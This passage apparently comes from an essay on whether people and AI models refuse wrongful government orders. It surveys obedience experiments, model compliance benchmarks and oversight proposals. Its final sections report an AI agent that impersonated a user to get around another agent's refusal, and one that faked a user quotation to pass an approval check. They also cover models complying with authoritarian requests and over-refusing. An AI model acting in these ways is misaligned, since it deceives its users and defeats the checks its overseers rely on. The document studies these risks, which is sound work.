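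The publicity that helped Anthropic also gave the department a reason to punish the company. In his memo, Michael treated its statements to the press as part of the security risk.

The department also had other suppliers, so it did not have to go without AI while it fought Anthropic. At the February meeting Hegseth said that it "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, though Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. A refusal by one company is like a refusal by one official whom the government can quickly replace. If all the leading suppliers had refused together, the department would have had to give way, use the Defense Production Act or settle for weaker models.

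One company can still have leverage if its model is better than the others. In April, while the government was defending the designations in court, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about Anthropic's Mythos model, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Lin found it hard to reconcile this with the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. The talks and the NSA's reported use of Mythos also suggest that officials found the best models difficult to give up, even from a company the president had banned.

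All of that leverage comes from the government's need to buy. The government had not built its own frontier model, so the case can't show what would happen if it had. A state AGI project with its own model would have no supplier to negotiate with and no contract terms to remove. An engineer on the project who objected to mass surveillance could resign or complain, but would not own the model. The engineer would probably also be bound by secrecy rules that did not apply to Amodei when he wrote his public refusal.

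## Experiments on whether people and AI systems refuse wrongful orders

Engineers can act as a check on mass surveillance only if they do object to it. Famous refusals, such as those in Seoul or during the Saturday Night Massacre, do not show how often people refuse. Psychologists have tried to measure this rate by ordering ordinary people to hurt a stranger.

### Forty men and a shock machine

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known of these experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts, he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, who thought they were assisting with the research. Each man sat at a panel of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. Whenever another man gave a wrong answer, the participant had to give him a stronger shock. The other man was an actor and felt nothing. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to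 go on.

Twenty-six of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram then changed one condition at a time, and in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* he reported very different rates of obedience.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a side task | 93% |
| The victim is in another room (the original experiment) | 65% |
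| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The participant must hold the victim's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |

Most of these groups had only 40 people, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Many officials who help to carry out an unlawful order are in the same position as the people in the top row, such as a clerk who exports a list of names but does not make the arrests.

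The bottom two rows favour the existing checks. People rarely continued after others had refused, so one official's refusal may lead several more to refuse. However, an agency that automates most of a department removes colleagues whose refusal might have encouraged the rest. Nobody continued to the end when two authorities disagreed, and an employee is in roughly that position when a judge forbids what the head of the agency has ordered.

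Critics have attacked Milgram's experiment for decades, both for its methods and for the distress it caused participants. Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined his records and reported in 2020 that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. If so, 65 per cent overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. The experimenter also argued with reluctant participants more than his script allowed. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that people continued because they believed in the research, not because they obey automatically.

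Two partial replications also found high obedience. In a United States experiment reported in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Burger found that 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people in Poland pressed the last of ten buttons. But in Burger's experiment, nobody went on after hearing the bluntest instruction, that they had no other choice. This result fits Haslam and Reicher's account, and it suggests that officials who believe a surveillance programme stops terrorists will be easier to recruit than officials who have only been given an order.

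Professional knowledge helps people refuse. In a 1966 study, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 American nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it, and a researcher had to stop them. When another team repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply.

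Recent American officials have both refused and carried out wrongful orders. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* describes Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis who quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating an immigration agent who had killed a woman. It also reports that many Social Security employees, fearing dismissal, kept giving DOGE access to records after a court had prohibited it. People do refuse, but a government can often avoid this by frightening its staff or dividing up the work.

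### The same dishonest instruction, given to people and to models

To find out what a government gains by replacing such people with AI systems, researchers have to give both the same instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) did this with two games. In one, a person privately sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning from one cent for each reported one to six cents for each reported six. In the other, a person earns money by sorting numbers and then declares the income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount goes to the Red Cross as a tax.

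Some participants acted as bosses and wrote instructions for an agent who would do the reporting. The agents were other people or language models. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the boss wanted, so refusing cost them money.

Nearly all human and AI agents followed honest instructions. When the boss asked for as much cheating as possible in the die game, people complied 42 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax game, people complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 61 per cent. Among other models tested in the die game, Llama 3.3 followed 79 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98 per cent. The gap between people and machines remained when the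 researchers swapped the instructions meant for each, so it did not come from how the bosses wrote.

Suppose an order needed five agents in a row to comply, and each behaved like those in the die game. If they decided independently, five people would all comply about 1 per cent of the time, and five copies of GPT-4 about 70 per cent. Identical copies tend to decide alike, so the true figure for GPT-4 would probably be closer to 93 per cent.

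The researchers then added warnings to the instructions. A specific statement that the agent was not permitted to misreport die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. It worked best when it came directly after the boss's words instead of in the model's background instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded best to the warnings. A legislature would have trouble using this approach, because it can't write a separate prohibition for every abuse, and the official whose instructions need the warning would have to leave it in place.

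AI also made the bosses less honest. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent told the truth. When they could set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. With the dial, they never had to tell anyone to lie. An official who wanted to target critics could likewise set an audit system to concentrate on "high-risk" taxpayers, without naming a critic or asking a subordinate to go after one.

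The games involved only a few cents, and the agents could not see any victim. The human agents were strangers hired for a short task, with no career to protect or oath to uphold, so 42 per cent is not an estimate of how often civil servants would obey. The models are about two years old, and developers have since trained newer ones to refuse more political abuses.

### Would-be dictators and current models

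In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested that training directly. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as using facial recognition to identify protest organisers or ending judges' independence on the pretext of modernising the courts. He made the requests in six ways, from an open demand to a routine programming job inside software that clearly served an authoritarian purpose. Other language models judged the answers.

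*I must delete the evidence* (2026) is a smaller test, run ten times for each model, in which a company's chief executive tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of a crime. The setting is a company rather than a government, but the developers rank in much the same order.

| Developer | Plain authoritarian requests | Order to destroy evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all | Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 refused every time |
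| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 resisted all | o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most | |
| xAI | Grok 4 complied with half | Grok 4 obeyed half the time |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 complied with nearly 80% | V3.2 refused once |
| Amazon | | Nova 2 obeyed every time |
| Z.ai | | GLM 4.7 obeyed every time |

The best models refused plain requests more reliably than Milgram's participants did, but they almost never refused when Hall presented the work as programming. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens' behaviour, and added a speed limit to a system for flagging criticism of officials. One of the few refusals came from Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to improve software for finding and disrupting dissidents. The programming requests resemble the top row of Milgram's table, and most work in a large organisation, because the task is small and somebody else does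 the harm.

Developers can raise their models' scores on such tests by training for them. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors. In a later round with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post critical of excessive refusals. Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret because a model trained on published ones may do worse on abuses that nobody has written down.

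*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used milder requests and a much larger sample. It asked 24 American and Chinese models for help with 576 ways of shifting power, in settings from families to governments, without specifying any means. The models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone. They refused 41 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society and 14 per cent of requests to take it from one person. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1 to 35 per cent across models.

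A low refusal rate is sometimes acceptable here, because wanting a superior's job is an ordinary ambition. But the models also helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Their odds of refusing were roughly twice as high when the request came from an AI agent instead of a person, which is mildly reassuring about a government in which AI agents pass orders to one another.

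Rank and wording can also change what a model does. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), AI agents given the lower status in a conversation were more likely to comply with unsafe requests, as people are. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol put a binding rule in the instructions of 12 models acting as purchasing assistants. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant models. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the rule was not phrased as a command. Scores on standard tests did not predict which models would break the rule, so a purchasing office would have to test for this itself.

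Models also often fail to recognise when a normal instruction has become illegal. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes ten European workplace scenarios in which an ordinary-looking order would break data protection or AI law. Eighteen models acted legally in 14 to 56 per cent of cases.

### Why a government office differs from a test

None of these experiments tested a model inside a real agency. Hall used the public versions with no background instructions. A government would write its own instructions, describe the work as lawful and authorised, and perhaps buy a version with different training. It could also split a project among hundreds of agents so that no agent had access to the whole project. These measures would probably lower refusal rates.

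AI models may refuse wrongful orders at different rates in tests than in a real agency. An AI agent in an agency may have access to the statute, the court order and the earlier emails, whereas a model in a test has a paragraph of text. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it, and a model that refuses a crude fictional dictator might help a deputy director who asks politely.

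*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) argues that public bodies need tests built on realistic tasks and data from their own work, with measures of cost and fairness. A useful test of whether an AI agent refuses wrongful orders would simulate a tax office, give the agent a month of normal cases, add a list of the president's critics and check whether the agent noticed. The test could not show what happens when the agent refuses and a determined official looks for another way to get the order carried out.

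### Training AI to refuse

If AI replaces the people who might refuse wrongful orders, the obvious remedy is to build AI that refuses them too. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors make the fullest legal argument for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for their users as readily as they would follow it. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, without giving the agents any rights. Developers would then have to build agents that refuse to break an important set of laws, no matter who gives the order. They think the case for this is strongest in government, where an agent may exercise the state's power to arrest, search or kill.

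Some companies have written similar ideas into their own rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train Claude, says that people seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the people involved act openly.

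Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies to the company's general-access models, so it does not settle how a special version such as Claude Gov should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should also put human oversight first for now. It may decline a task openly, but it should not deceive the people responsible for it or resist retraining. Someone with the authority to retrain the model can therefore remove its refusal.

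OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, rules out helping with mass surveillance, persecution or the erosion of participation in civic life. Neither company wants its models to act as informers on their own initiative. OpenAI tells its models not to act as self-appointed enforcers of law or morality, and Anthropic considers Claude's judgement too unreliable for unauthorised whistleblowing. That is sensible while models make so many mistakes, but it means that when AI replaces staff, the press loses human sources and the models do not take their place.

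Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, the magazine THE Journal reported in September 2026. The code requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The draft had not yet been used in training. Human control protects people from an AI that goes wrong by itself, but whether it protects them from an official who misuses the AI depends on which human has control and what the rules forbid.

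### Whose reading of the law

An AI that follows the law needs to know what the law is, which can be difficult, as the wiretapping programme that began in 2001 shows. The statute required warrants for much of the programme, but the attorney general certified each renewal as lawful until March 2004, when the Justice Department refused. A law-following AI that deferred to the attorney general would have run the programme for more than two years, while one that relied on its own reading of the statute would have refused on the first day. The White House would then have complained that a machine was overruling the government's chief lawyer during a terrorist emergency.

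Forethought lists questions that nobody has settled yet, including which laws such a system should follow, how sure it must be that an action is illegal, and which kinds of work the duty should cover. It also suggests a narrower rule, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions could otherwise approve harmful uses of AI. A workable arrangement might let the AI accept the government's reading of the law on disputed points, unless it conflicts with a court order that names the agency. That arrangement would have stopped the transfer of Social Security records to DOGE while the court's order stood, though not the wiretapping in 2001.

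Respect for rules can also help people who take power illegitimately. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model might enforce a usurper's decrees as carefully as a legislature's statutes. In an example from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, Claude Opus 4 declined to write political material criticising a government, partly because the material might put people at risk.

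Refusals can also follow a government's interests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help one state influence the public in another, and most did so at least some of the time. All but one of the Chinese-developed models became less willing, by 55 to 78 percentage points, when the claims were factually grounded but critical of China. The study does not establish why, but training that makes a model refuse a dictator's requests could also make it refuse requests from his critics.

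### A version that does not refuse

A government that dislikes refusals can look for a model that doesn't refuse. Llama 4 Maverick, which refused nothing in Hall's test, is free to download, but it is much weaker than the best models. As long as every leading model refuses to help with a coup, anyone planning one must use weaker AI. That constraint disappears if one leading developer sells a compliant version, or if the state trains its own model.

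Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company uses for testing. A government that seized or nationalised a laboratory might find such a model on the laboratory's computers. Hall doubts that any safeguard inside a model can stop the head of a laboratory or a powerful official, and argues that the limits must come from rules on those people.

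Officials may also be able to persuade a model to carry out wrongful orders. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A deputy director may therefore be able to get a model's help with an unapproved search by telling it that the attorney general has approved the search.

An AI agent can also try to replace another agent that refuses. In one case that Anthropic found while monitoring its own staff's use, Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a software review, and the second agent refused because the user had not requested it directly. Fable 5.1 then tried to start another agent with a message in which it posed as the user, but a separate safeguard blocked the attempt. Nothing important was at stake, and Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored.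 But software can try a new agent in seconds, whereas Nixon needed an evening to find someone who would carry out his order.

### The objection that nobody elected the AI

Even if the refusals hold, an AI could also decline an official's request that voters support and a court would allow, because a company trained it to be cautious. Hall takes this objection seriously. A request to score how citizens engage with public services could come from a harmless planning office or from a police state, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Elected governments and courts already exist to decide such questions, and a private company's training rules have no democratic authority to overrule them. Hegseth made the same complaint about Anthropic's contract.

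Refusing to help gives an AI model less power than governing would. If a model will not draft an order, an official can write it by hand, and a soldier who refuses to fire does not take command of the army. This holds while people can still do the work. Once an agency has no staff who know how, the model's refusal becomes a veto. Automating more of government therefore strengthens both the case for AI that refuses and the objection that refusal gives it too much power.

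The objection is strongest against long lists of prohibitions that a company writes alone. It is much weaker against a short list that a legislature enacts, because elected officials would have set the limits themselves. Such a list could prohibit acts such as disobeying court orders, cancelling elections or using force against lawmakers, and a judge could decide disputed cases. But legislators might have to override a veto to pass the statute, and an agency might need an answer long before a judge could give one.

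### Checking a refusal that is secret

A law requiring AI to refuse wrongful orders does little if nobody outside the executive can test whether the AI would refuse them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that every American body now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive, and that their evaluations are classified. These bodies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours China or its own developer, but little reason to look for one that favours the president. Developers depend on the executive for contracts and export licences, so they may anticipate what it wants without being threatened.

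Less evidence may also be published in future. In June 2026 officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its results, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is a little-known news tracker, so this report needs confirmation. By then the centre had published more than 40 evaluations.

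Testing a model from outside has limits. In an experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's internal data and training material succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. The Foundation therefore wants Congress to give that access to the Government Accountability Office or to a new body outside the executive. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and that no second model is used for the sensitive work.

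Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log everything their AI does and keep the logs as federal records. Systems would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a body like the foreign surveillance court. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could also answer congressional subpoenas automatically, and whether a separate AI could audit it without revealing secrets. These are proposals and research questions, and no government has tried them on this scale.

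Automatic reports could easily overwhelm a committee. If an agency's AI took 10 million actions a day and flagged one in a thousand, the committee would receive 10,000 reports daily. Twenty staff reading 50 each would get through a tenth of them, so the committee would need its own AI to sort the rest. The logs must also record what people actually said. In another of Anthropic's cases, Fable 5.1 got past a check that required the user's approval by supplying a quotation the user had never written. An auditor reading only the model's account would have believed that the user had authorised the deletion.

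The blog post *Rapid fire governance* goes further than the lawyers do. It proposes giving Congress as much computing power as the executive, having automated inspectors read every input and output of the executive's AI, and letting Congress quickly cut off payment for that AI if it found abuses. Several independently built AI systems would also audit one another. People would have to examine how the first auditor was made, while humans still do much of that work, to know that it is trustworthy. Inspectors would therefore have to start before the laboratories automate their research, because afterward they would have to rely on AI they had no way to check.

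Courts need their own AI tools because a judge cannot put an AI system under oath. An AI working for the court could, for example, read a million tax files in private and calculate whether the president's critics were more likely to be audited than similar taxpayers. The judge could publish the result without exposing anyone's return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such help might also weaken the traditional reason for deferring to the executive, which is that it has expertise judges lack. The court would still have to order the agency to hand over complete files, and a person or AI at the agency would have to obey.
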